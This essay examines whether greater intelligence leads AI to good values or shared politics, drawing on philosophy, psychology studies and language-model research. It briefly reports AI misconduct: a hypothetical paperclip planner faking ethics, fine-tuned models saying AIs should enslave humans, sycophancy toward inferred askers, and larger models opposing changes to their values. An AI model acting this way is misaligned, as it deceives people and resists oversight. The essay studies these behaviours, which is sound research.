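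*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes a switch in arguments about AI risk from the modest claim that a hostile superintelligence is possible to the much stronger claim that one is likely. That is a fair criticism of anyone who argues this way. To estimate how likely bad goals are, we need to know how developers will build and train the machine. But the modest claim is enough to refute the view that intelligence alone guarantees good values.

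### Two planners with the same knowledge

David Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. For example, people who believe it is raining will take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry.

Imagine two AI planners, each in charge of a steel mill. They have the same knowledge and are equally good at searching for plans and predicting the results. They differ only in how they score a plan, one by the lives it saves and the other by the paperclips it produces. Both make these predictions:

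| Plan | Lives saved | Paperclips made |
|---|---|---|
| Make some hospital equipment and some wire | 400 | 100 million |
| Make only hospital equipment | 900 | 0 |
| Make only wire for paperclips | 0 | 250 million |

In this case, greater intelligence makes the two planners behave less alike. If they can think only of the mixed plan, both will carry it out, and nobody watching could tell them apart. If they can find all three plans, one will make hospital equipment and the other will make wire.

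Suppose both planners take an ethics exam that asks which plan is morally best. Assuming that saving lives matters more than making paperclips, both can answer correctly and defend the answer with the same excellent essay. The paperclip planner has a reason to do well if its owners have promised a second mill to any machine that passes, since it could then make more paperclips. It uses the right answer, like any other fact, only when doing so helps it make paperclips.

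Armstrong suggests something similar for a more humanlike mind. He imagines taking a charity worker obsessed with saving strangers' lives and replacing the goal of "saving lives" with "maximizing the number of paperclips", though he admits this is speculative. He also quotes a commenter who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

The example assumes that a machine can fully understand what is right without this affecting how it scores plans. Hume's opponents deny this, so the example illustrates their disagreement with him but doesn't settle it.

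### Why reflection might leave the goal alone

People sometimes change their goals after thinking about them, and a superintelligence could presumably think about its goals too. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip maximizer asking whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To answer, it needs a standard for comparing goals, and its only standard is how many paperclips would result. It will usually make more paperclips by keeping its current goal, so it keeps that goal.

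There are exceptions. In another of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to smash the paperclip maximizer and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer agrees, the other AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximizer changes its goal because that is the best way to get paperclips, regardless of what ecosystems are worth.

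The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow interest in making paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier." He later admitted that this argument is a little circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. Someone who thinks that moral truths motivate everyone who knows them would reject that assumption.

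### Can a moral judgment motivate by itself?

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that no one knowingly does wrong. He says that people who seem to give in to temptation have made a mistake of measurement, because a pleasure close at hand looks larger than the pain that will follow, just as nearby objects look larger than distant ones. If he is right, a superintelligence should behave extremely well, since it would measure better than anyone. But his argument assumes that everyone already wants what is good and only misjudges how to get it. The paperclip planner doesn't fit this assumption, because it measures correctly but wants something other than the good.

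A more modern view, motivational internalism, connects moral judgment directly to motivation. Myers and Everett cite Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau for the view that moral reasons by their nature motivate any rational agent. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung considers a strong version, on which anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. If this version is correct, and there are moral truths that a superintelligence can find, it seems to follow that the superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

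Häggström calls this combination of views a "Tall Order." Dung reports that in the 2020 survey of philosophers, 65 percent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned toward moral realism. They were split on internalism, with 41 percent for it and 45 percent against. If opinions on the two questions were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both views, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

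*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* bases its case on moral realism, to which it assigns a probability of about 85 percent. It also argues that we lose nothing by assuming realism is true, because if realism is false, nothing matters. Even if that were good advice on how to live, it wouldn't make a machine more likely to behave well.

Psychopaths seem to be a problem for internalism, because some can explain why killing is wrong but don't care. Internalists usually reply that such a person isn't making a sincere moral judgment, and that by "wrong" he means only that other people call killing wrong.

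Dung accepts this reply and applies it to machines. Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips. Internalism implies that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, but doesn't rule out such a machine. Because internalists count a judgment as moral only if it motivates, they would still have to show that a highly intelligent machine must make judgments of that kind. Intelligence alone doesn't seem to guarantee that it would.

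Real psychopaths may be less clear-cut than the ones in philosophical examples. According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton points to their cognitive deficits as evidence that people learn to respond to moral considerations and to other kinds of evidence together. If machines learn the same way, a developer might not be able to remove a machine's responsiveness to moral considerations without damaging its responsiveness to other evidence. Dung answers that this concerns a machine's abilities, not its goals. That answer seems too quick if responding to a moral consideration includes caring about it.

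Dung's evidence from existing machines is stronger. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximize a reward its developers specify, and it can become very good at maximizing almost any reward, however pointless. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because this earned them points. But Dung acknowledges that researchers don't yet know whether such a wide variety of rewards could produce a machine able to handle complex real-world tasks of many kinds.

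Even sincere moral motivation might be too weak to change what a machine pursues. Bostrom points out that the orthogonality thesis could still hold if other desires can override that motivation. Suppose the paperclip planner comes to care about people and values each life as much as 1,000 paperclips. Making only hospital equipment scores 900 × 1,000, or 900,000, while making only wire scores 250 million. The planner would choose the hospital equipment only if it valued a life at more than about 278,000 paperclips.

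### Do ethics professors behave better?

Ethics professors offer a rough test of how far moral reflection changes human behavior. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. They asked about eight topics, including voting, eating meat, giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother. For some of these, they could also compare what people said with what they did.

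Schwitzgebel (2011) reports in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* that ethicists set somewhat stricter standards than two comparison groups, but there was no issue on which they behaved significantly better than both. They also weren't consistently better at living up to their own standards. Their behavior matched their stated views more closely than the other groups' did on voting, but less closely on charity.

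Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us* (2019) describes a repeat of the survey with 417 German-speaking professors. Ethicists again behaved no better on most issues, and the main exception was vegetarianism.

*The Behavior of Ethicists* describes a study of library records in which 8.5 percent of the ethics books that were off the shelf had gone missing, compared with 5.7 percent of other philosophy books. The borrowers may have been students, though, and the true difference could be close to zero. Philosophers don't seem to expect much of ethicists. When the researchers asked 136 people at a philosophy conference in 2007, only 35 percent thought ethicists behaved better than other philosophers, while 46 percent saw no difference and 19 percent thought they behaved worse.

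This is weak evidence about machines. Ethicists may know no more moral truths than anyone else, in which case their ordinary behavior doesn't show that moral knowledge fails to motivate. They also get tired, busy and hungry, which could keep them from acting on what they know. Still, they hold themselves to a stricter standard and behave no better, which is some evidence against Socrates' view that people who know what is good will do it.

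### Must a consistent agent respect others?

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from the bare fact that an agent acts for purposes. He argued that such an agent considers its purposes worth pursuing and can't pursue any of them without some freedom and well-being, so it must claim a right to both. Since it can base this claim only on being an agent, it must grant the same right to every other agent or contradict itself.

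Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, applies this argument to AI. If someone could turn it into a formal proof, he thinks, even a superintelligence could not get around it, just as no superintelligence could square the circle with ruler and compass. (Myers and Everett credit this use of Gewirth to Mark Waser, but Armstrong credits it to Kornai and describes Waser's argument separately.)

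Gewirth's argument is weakest where it moves from needing something to having a right to it. The paperclip planner needs electricity and would prefer that nobody cut off the supply. But it can treat this need as a fact about its plans, without thinking that anyone has a duty to keep the power on. If it never claims a right for itself, it doesn't contradict itself by denying one to us.

Kornai also points out that a machine might not recognize humans as agents of the relevant kind, given how often we ignore one another's rights, and that agents can live with contradictions. The comparison with geometry fails on this second point, because many people act against the principles they profess, while nobody can square the circle. Kornai imagines a machine deciding, on moral grounds, to get rid of all of humanity except one family and start again.

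He was still applying Gewirth's principle to AI in his slides for *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations* (2025), where agents declare that they can set their own goals and, by doing so, submit to the principle. A language model can easily produce such a declaration, but that wouldn't make it follow the principle.

According to Armstrong, Waser argues that certain moral systems are attractors, meaning that an AI that started with a few mild constraints would drift toward them. Cooperation often helps agents achieve their goals, so many intelligent agents would plausibly learn to cooperate. But Armstrong notes that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once doing so no longer served its goals. The paperclip planner might treat its steelworkers well as long as they were more productive than the robots that could replace them.

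### Goals too complicated to program

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) tries to show that having complicated goals would lead a machine to ethics. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" is vague. It leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips too small to hold paper, or paperclips made when there is no paper left and nobody to use them. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so Petersen thinks the machine would have to work out for itself what its goal is.

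Learning a final goal is harder than learning an instrumental one, which the machine can test by whether it serves the final goal. To judge a final goal, the machine would seem to need a further standard, which would then be its real final goal. Petersen proposes that it could instead look for coherence, adjusting its beliefs and possible goals until they fit together. This includes coherence over time. He borrows an example from the philosophers Derek Parfit and Sharon Street about Hortense, who doesn't mind pain as long as it falls on a future Tuesday. To save on anesthetic, she books painful surgery for a Tuesday. She knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital.

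A coherent machine would avoid such conflicts by treating its future selves as partners. Because software can copy itself, the machine would not sharply distinguish a future self from a descendant. It would also see itself as continuing the projects of its designers, who wanted paperclips that people could use. The designers' goals are tied to those of other people, so the machine would try to reconcile everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this may simply be what ethical reasoning is.

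The argument is ingenious, but its step from a goal back to the designers' reasons for it is doubtful. People know that natural selection gave them sexual desire because it led to children, yet many use contraception. A machine could likewise understand why its designers wanted paperclips without adopting their reasons.

Petersen sees other gaps. One is that a version of the emperor Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be perfectly coherent. Another is that someone might specify a paperclip so exactly that the machine had nothing left to work out, and he says we could then be in serious trouble. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be highly ethical at about 30 percent. In *Machines learning values* (2020), he still lists how a system could learn its final values as a problem.

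Even if Petersen is right, Anna shouldn't expect the machine to take her side. In reconciling everyone's goals, it would have to include Ben's.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the standard argument for AI risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The argument begins with a machine that outperforms humans in nearly every area and so escapes our control. They call this kind of ability general intelligence, and think it should include the ability to reflect on goals. The argument's next premise is that intelligence can be combined with any goal. They accept this only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has been given.

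Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who worry about AI risk say it could realize that bribing its opponent, or even killing all humans, would help it win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can reason about so much beyond the game couldn't also realize that some things matter more than winning.

Häggström replies that a machine whose goal is to win can consider the thought that something matters more than winning without accepting it. It can also consider the thought that the moon is made of green cheese, which it rejects because it is intelligent. If "matters more" means "leads to more wins", then nothing matters more than winning. A moral realist will object to this definition, and Häggström accepts that his reply fails if some moral truths motivate everyone who knows them.

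Dung's answer is that the machine may realize that human lives matter more than Go and still not care. This answer doesn't depend on how we define our terms. Müller and Cannon anticipate something like it but say it needs more argument, and they wonder whether a machine without motivation would be dangerous at all. But a machine can lack moral motivation and still be highly motivated to win at Go.

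One of Müller and Cannon's examples also counts against their argument. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who follows orders, and general intelligence to a general who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general still wants to win the war. She reconsiders her smaller goals to serve that larger one, and the Go machine could do the same. Müller and Cannon have found a real ambiguity, but the argument for AI risk depends only on a machine being good at achieving its goals in the wider world. They agree that such a machine could do great damage if people designed it badly.

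Another way to link intelligence and goodness is to define intelligence so that it includes good values. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, a recent paper, comes close to this by treating reasoning and evaluation as a single capacity, so that a mind able to find an equation elegant can also recognize a moral difference between two situations. One reader replied that a superintelligence could recognize elegance without thinking that elegance made anything valuable.

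The claim that an intelligent machine would pursue what is moral needs evidence if it describes how minds develop. If it is only part of the definition of "intelligence", it doesn't make anyone safer, just as defining a "driver" as someone who always stops at red lights wouldn't make it safer to cross the street. Under that definition, the paperclip planner would no longer count as intelligent, but it would still outwit us.

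### If moral truths do motivate machines

Suppose all these doubts are misplaced, and a superintelligence would find the moral truth and act on it. Häggström recalls that Bostrom considered this possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If pleasure is the only thing of value, the machine would have reason to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are unlikely to be the best design for this, so it would kill us. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine would leave us the Milky Way and convert the rest of the universe.

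Armstrong suggested to Häggström that the orthogonality thesis and the view that every superintelligence would end up with the same goal are two extremes, with other possibilities between them. A machine's goals might change as it reflects and then settle at one of several end points, depending on where they began. Its final goals would then depend on both its reflection and the values its developers gave it at the start. Anna and Ben could both be right that the machine would reach better politics through reflection, and still have good reason to argue over who should train it.

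## Whether abler people and more capable language models agree about politics

If intelligence led people to the correct politics, the most able Democrats and Republicans should disagree less than other partisans. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested a narrow version of this prediction on 1,111 American adults. They measured each person's numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason carefully with numbers. Each person then read a table of results from an invented study and decided what the results showed.

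Some tables were about a skin cream and others about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example of the second kind:

| | Cities where crime rose | Cities where crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with gun control, or 75 percent, and in 107 of the 128 cities without it, or 84 percent, so the cities with gun control did better. Many people notice that 223 is by far the largest number and conclude that gun control led to more crime. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for some participants, which made the opposite answer correct.

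Overall, 59 percent of participants answered incorrectly. More numerate people did better on the skin cream problem, whatever their party. On the handgun ban problem, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited a person's politics. Among people who had solved three of the numeracy problems, partisans were an estimated 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the data supported their side than if the data contradicted it. Among people who had solved seven, the gap was 45 points. This 20-point difference has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true effect could be small.

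Kahan and colleagues think that partisans accept a careless answer if they like it and check it if they don't, and that the more numerate can then find the mistake. This may even be sensible for the individual, since one voter's error about handguns has almost no effect on policy, but a voter who disagrees with everyone at church or at work can lose friends. An AI doesn't face that risk, though its developers can reward some conclusions and penalize others.

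### What later studies found

Most attempts to repeat the result have failed or been inconclusive. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) counts one success, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. One of the six failures, *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues), tested 746 people on immigration. People's politics affected how they read the table, but the more numerate weren't more polarized.

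The original researchers had suggested that small, unrepresentative samples caused some of the failures. Stagnaro and his coauthors therefore recruited 2,355 people from a representative panel of Americans, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. They used the same numbers and added tables about health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

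People were about 9 points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, but numeracy improved their accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether it suited them or not. On gun control, this gap was larger among the less numerate (19 points) than among the more numerate (2 points), although the contrast could be due to chance. The results resembled the original ones only on taxes, and that could be due to chance too.

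This is the better evidence, and it is fairly encouraging for anyone who hopes that intelligence reduces political disagreement, because abler people read the data more accurately even when they disliked the answer. A superintelligence would presumably never misread such a table, but it would still have to decide which studies to trust and how to weigh fewer crimes against the freedom to carry a gun.

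Ability seems to help less when people judge arguments than when they read tables. In 2007, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported two experiments on myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence and arguments in a way that favors one's own side. In these experiments, 1,484 university students judged factual claims related to their own habits or background, such as how dangerous secondhand smoke is. Smokers and nonsmokers disagreed, but students with higher cognitive ability showed about as much bias as the rest.

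In another of their experiments, American students learned that a car was far more likely than most to kill people in other vehicles. About three quarters wanted to ban a German car with this record from American roads, but only about half thought Germany should ban an American car with the same record. Again, ability made little difference to this gap. Apparently, people can be very good at reasoning and still not think to consider the other side's view.

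### The politics of able people

Abler people differ slightly from others in their politics, but not in a way that favors one party. In 2015, Emma Onraet and colleagues combined 67 studies and found an average correlation of about −0.20 between cognitive ability and right-wing attitudes, mostly on social questions such as obedience to authority and tradition. In 2022, Alexander Jedinger and Axel Burger combined studies of economic attitudes and found a positive correlation of about 0.07 between cognitive ability and conservative economic attitudes.

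These are weak relationships. If both traits follow bell curves and the correlation between them is r, the share of people with above-average ability who also lean the predicted way is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

With a correlation of 0.20, about 56 percent of people with above-average ability would be less socially conservative than average. With a correlation of 0.07, about 52 percent would be more economically conservative than average. Ben could cite the second figure in support of lower taxes, but it is only two percentage points above the 50 percent expected with no correlation.

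Even these differences may have little to do with finding the right answers. People who score well on ability tests tend to stay in school longer, and universities expose them to particular political views. They also tend to earn more, which gives them a personal reason to oppose taxes. And many able people can make the same mistake, as when many leading scientists supported eugenics a century ago.

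### What chatbots' political leanings measure

Language models allow a more direct comparison because researchers can ask models of very different ability the same questions. Most models lean left on political tests. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which 76 percent of 43 models favored the Democrats in the 2024 presidential race. Every model in a 2025 test with 2,500 political statements scored left of center. In the role-play scenarios of *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). The exception was Grok, which averaged about −8 but varied so much that its true average could be zero.

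Training could make language models lean left even if they haven't discovered, as Anna might conclude, that the left is correct by reading everything. Astral Codex Ten's *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?* discusses tests of early models, in which training for helpfulness strengthened both liberal and conservative answers but shifted the balance to the left. The blog's explanation is that a model rewarded for being nice learns to answer as a nice person would, even on questions where niceness is irrelevant. If its training text associates niceness with liberals, the model will sound liberal. Larger models mostly seemed to learn this faster, though the graph showing this may be mislabeled.

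A model's answers also depend on who appears to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models the 500 most partisan questions from a large set of American surveys. They varied only how the asker described themselves, and compared the models' answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans.

| Who is asking | Share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
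|---|---|
| No description | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The two lowest figures for the Republican, 14 and 15 percent, came from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which both reason before they answer. So reasoning did not make these models stick to one political position.

Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the models guess who is asking even when they aren't told. When the researchers asked the models to describe the person, 94 percent of the answers mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. Asked which answer this person wanted on 30 very partisan questions, the models picked the Democratic one 75 percent of the time. That fits the theory, but a model might just pick the answer it would give to anyone. The models that started furthest left also moved furthest right when the asker was a Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel take this as a sign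 of accommodation, but they tested only six models, and those furthest left had the most room to move right.

### Models that resemble their makers

If intelligence determined a model's politics, its country of origin shouldn't matter much. Maarten Buyl and colleagues had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures born after 1850, then asked each model how favorable its own description was, which avoided asking for political opinions directly. They repeated this in six languages.

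*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the models' judgments largely matched the politics of the places where they were built. Western models gave more favorable descriptions of people associated with human rights and inclusivity. Chinese models favored people associated with state stability and economic control, and were harsher on Chinese dissidents. Models from Arabic-speaking countries often favored supporters of free markets. Models from the same country also differed, with Google's Gemini preferring progressives and environmentalists while Grok leaned toward conservative nationalism.

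The same model often leaned differently in Chinese than in English, so the disagreement can't all be due to some models being more capable than others. This weakens a possible defence of convergence, that the best models may be closest to the truth. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the effects may be relatively small when considered in isolation. He also thinks that neutrality can't be defined, so the study doesn't show which country's models are biased and which are right.

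### Larger models have more similar values

The strongest evidence for convergence comes from comparisons of small and large models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They then looked for a set of scores, or utilities, that would explain each model's choices. In the kind of statistical model they used, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

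Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If the kayak has an average utility of 1.0, a horse has 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the kayak about 73 percent of the time.

More capable models fitted this description better. Their preferences rarely formed a circle, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to ten dollars and ten dollars to a kayak. For the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the sets of three outcomes produced such a circle. More capable models also had more similar utilities to one another than less capable models did. On 150 American policy proposals, most of the models clustered together, in line with earlier reports that models lean left.

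Some of the values behind these choices are clearly not moral insights. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. However, more capable models generally had a weaker preference for outcomes that would give them power over others by force. Mazeika and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the models became more alike because they were trained on overlapping text.

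Larger models also come closer to average human judgments in some moral dilemmas. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of language models on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must choose whom to kill. For comparison, he used an online experiment that had collected 40 million human decisions. He measured how strongly each of nine factors, such as age, social status and the number of people, influenced a model's choices, then calculated the distance D from the human averages. This distance shrank as the model's size S grew:

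D ∝ S^(−0.10).

A model ten times as large was therefore about 21 percent closer to people. At that rate, a model would have to be about 1,000 times as large to halve the distance. An earlier study of the same dilemmas, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), found a weaker relationship between size and agreement with people, with exceptions within some model families.

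A model can agree with people about these dilemmas without being right. On average, the participants preferred to spare people of higher social status, so a model that treated an executive and a homeless person equally would score worse on this factor. The participants also came mostly from Western countries, and Takemoto notes that the results might differ if the models were compared with another culture's judgments.

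### Closer to people or further away?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether advanced models share human values. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten leading models and 47 people answered a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as benevolence, tradition and power, and made choices in everyday scenarios. The models' average results correlated with the human averages at 0.91 on the questionnaire and 0.99 in the scenarios. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey and found that advanced models clustered tightly at or beyond the edge of the human range.

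Both findings can be true, because a correlation doesn't measure how strongly someone holds their values. Suppose people rate tradition, pleasure and kindness at 3, 4 and 5 on average, and a model rates them at 1, 4 and 7. The correlation is perfect because both sets of ratings are in the same order and evenly spaced, but the model's ratings for tradition and kindness each differ from the human average by 2 points. The two studies also used different questions, and 47 people are a small sample of humanity.

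Zhang and colleagues' results count against the idea that models approach the human average as they improve. The closed models in their main comparison, which included most of the best-known models, were further from that average than the smaller open models. Most of the closed models were closest to the rarest of five human types, people who put a high value on excitement, power and independence and made up only about 10 percent of the survey's respondents. A believer in moral progress could reply that a wiser mind should differ from the average person, but it would be odd if moral progress led to valuing excitement and power so highly.

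### Why unanimous machines are weak evidence

When ten doctors make the same diagnosis, their agreement is stronger evidence if each examined the patient than if nine read the first doctor's notes. Agreement among language models is likewise weaker evidence because they learn from much of the same text and companies train them with similar methods.

Suppose Anna thinks a wealth tax is as likely to be just as unjust. She believes that any one model will endorse it with a probability of 60 percent if it is just and 40 percent if it isn't. If ten models reached their views independently and all endorsed the tax, the odds in its favor would be

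(0.6/0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1,

so she should be about 98 percent sure. If a single shared influence decided all ten answers, they would count as one, and she should be only 60 percent sure.

Now suppose she assigns just a 10 percent chance to a shared influence. The odds are then

(0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6¹⁰) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 1.6 to 1,

which makes her about 62 percent sure. The small suspicion has such a large effect because ten independent models of this kind would rarely agree. Even if the tax were just, all ten would endorse it only 0.6 percent of the time. Their agreement is therefore a strong sign that something other than independent judgment produced it.

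*Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) gives an example of models agreeing. Chupilkin gave models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so that they didn't have to endorse any particular one. In half the trials, he added a sensitive statement. If adding it raises the average count from 2.0 to 2.6, the model accepts the statement about 60 percent of the time.

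All three models showed some approval of the claim that mass surveillance can sometimes be justified. The models from Anthropic and Google also showed some approval of similar claims about torture, discrimination and a first nuclear strike, while OpenAI's GPT-5 showed almost none. The word "sometimes" makes these claims fairly mild. Still, few opponents of surveillance would change their minds because three models approved of it, and Anna has no better reason to defer to models that agree with her about taxes.

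### Changing a model's values without making it smarter

Developers routinely change a model's values while leaving its intelligence roughly the same, which should be hard if more intelligence produced better values. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens. On questions it hadn't trained on, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73 to 91 percent, and its political bias visibly decreased. Other language models played the citizens, so the assembly may not represent real Americans, but the experiment shows how easily more training can shift a model's preferences.

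The direction of the shift depends on the training. Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. This training moved Alibaba's Qwen models almost straight toward average human values, but earlier Llama models in quite a different direction.

Training on a narrow task can also change values that seem unrelated to it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, for example that AIs should enslave humans. This happened in about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions. The original model almost never gave such answers, and a difference in intelligence is unlikely to explain the change.

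To improve the values of older Claude models, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained them to give people advice about ethical dilemmas (*Teaching Claude Why*, May 2026). The models' own misbehavior in a test with fictional dilemmas fell to almost nothing. Training models directly on cases resembling the test improved their test scores but not their behavior in separate audits. The first result is mildly encouraging for people who think that moral understanding affects conduct, because practice in giving advice carried over to the models' own behavior. But the developers had decided what counted as good advice.

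These experiments support the orthogonality thesis only for the kinds of models tested. The values of more capable models might be harder to change, whether or not those values are correct. In the choices that Mazeika and colleagues studied, larger models were more opposed to having their values changed in the future.

### What would count in favor of convergence

Agreement between models can still be some evidence that they are right, even if they had similar training. Schoolchildren learn multiplication from similar textbooks, and they all say seven times eight is 56 because the textbooks are right. Human writing contains centuries of moral argument, and a more capable model may be better at telling the good arguments from the bad ones. Models from competing companies also rank basic values in nearly the same order, and people rank them that way too.

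But this agreement is about broad values. Anna and Ben both value kindness and security but still disagree about taxes. *Knowing But Not Doing* also found only a weak match between the values models declared and those they acted on, so even complete agreement on a questionnaire might not predict how they would act.

If reflection led models to the same values, they would become more alike as they reflected. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes 54 runs in which six models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. Some values appeared in most runs of every model, but they were already in the first version. Later versions added more about adaptability, safety and care. An emphasis on admitting uncertainty was common in the Claude models and GPT-5.1 and rare in GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini. So the models seem to have started with their shared values rather than reached them through reflection.

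Newer models haven't clearly become more neutral either. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) tested how eight models answered questions using politically slanted sources. Neither newer nor larger models consistently gave answers with a smaller share of biased information, and larger versions of two model families repeated more of the slanted facts from left, right and center sources. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, the newest Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, were closer to average human values than most other closed models and gave much more varied answers, but GPT-5 was still in the cluster far from the human average. Companies have since released more capable models, which could behave differently.

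A better test would separate the effect of intelligence from the effect of training data. Researchers could train models of increasing size on writing from before 1700 and ask them about slavery. A few authors had condemned it by then, so one condemnation would prove little. But if the small models' answers defended slavery and the large models' answers consistently rejected it, greater ability would be a plausible explanation. Researchers could also train one family of models on left-wing writing and another on right-wing writing, and see whether the two families' answers about taxes became more similar as the models grew.

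## The dispute over "woke" and "truth-seeking" AI

Public figures have argued about the political leanings of chatbots since at least 2023. Many conservatives think that chatbots lean left because their makers or their training text distort them. Some people on the left reply that chatbots lean left because the facts support left-wing views. Both groups expect an undistorted AI to agree with them.

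In April 2023, Elon Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that ChatGPT had a liberal bias and that he would build a rival called TruthGPT. He wanted a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe" (Fortune, 2023). According to Inquirer Technology's *Elon Musk says he will start ‘TruthGPT’ AI* (2023), he thought this might also be "the best path to safety" because such an AI would find humans interesting and leave them alive. Developers would have to give the AI curiosity as a goal, so the plan doesn't conflict with the orthogonality thesis. But curiosity doesn't guarantee good treatment, since scientists find mice interesting and still dissect them.

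### Rewriting Grok's instructions

Musk's company xAI released its chatbot, Grok, later that year. Musk and his fans often found its answers too "woke," according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, a summary of the newspaper's 2025 analysis. xAI could change the answers quickly by editing the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation. The Times recreated earlier versions of Grok with system prompts from different dates, then asked each version 41 political questions.

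One question put to Grok was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. The May 16, 2025 version gave no answer "without neutral statistics." In June, Grok's reply to a user on X, Musk's social network, was that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly," a claim several studies support. Musk said Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. The July 6 version, which had instructions to be "politically incorrect," associated the left with "more violent incidents."

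The last two answers could both be true. If left-wing attackers committed ten assaults that killed nobody and right-wing attackers committed two shootings that killed six people, left-wing violence would be more frequent and right-wing violence would be deadlier. Accurate counts wouldn't settle whether the number of attacks or the number of deaths matters more.

Musk also objected when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that he said he would "fix that by morning," and that Grok then named low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns.

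Some of xAI's edits to Grok's prompt are defensible. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes an instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased." Journalists have opinions, and a chatbot shouldn't repeat them as facts. The prompt also allowed politically incorrect claims only if Grok could substantiate them.

The edits gave xAI only partial control. FlowingData (2025) quotes the Times's finding that by July 11, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers to about a third of the questions had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Since xAI made most of these changes by editing the prompt, the model's intelligence presumably stayed about the same while its politics changed.

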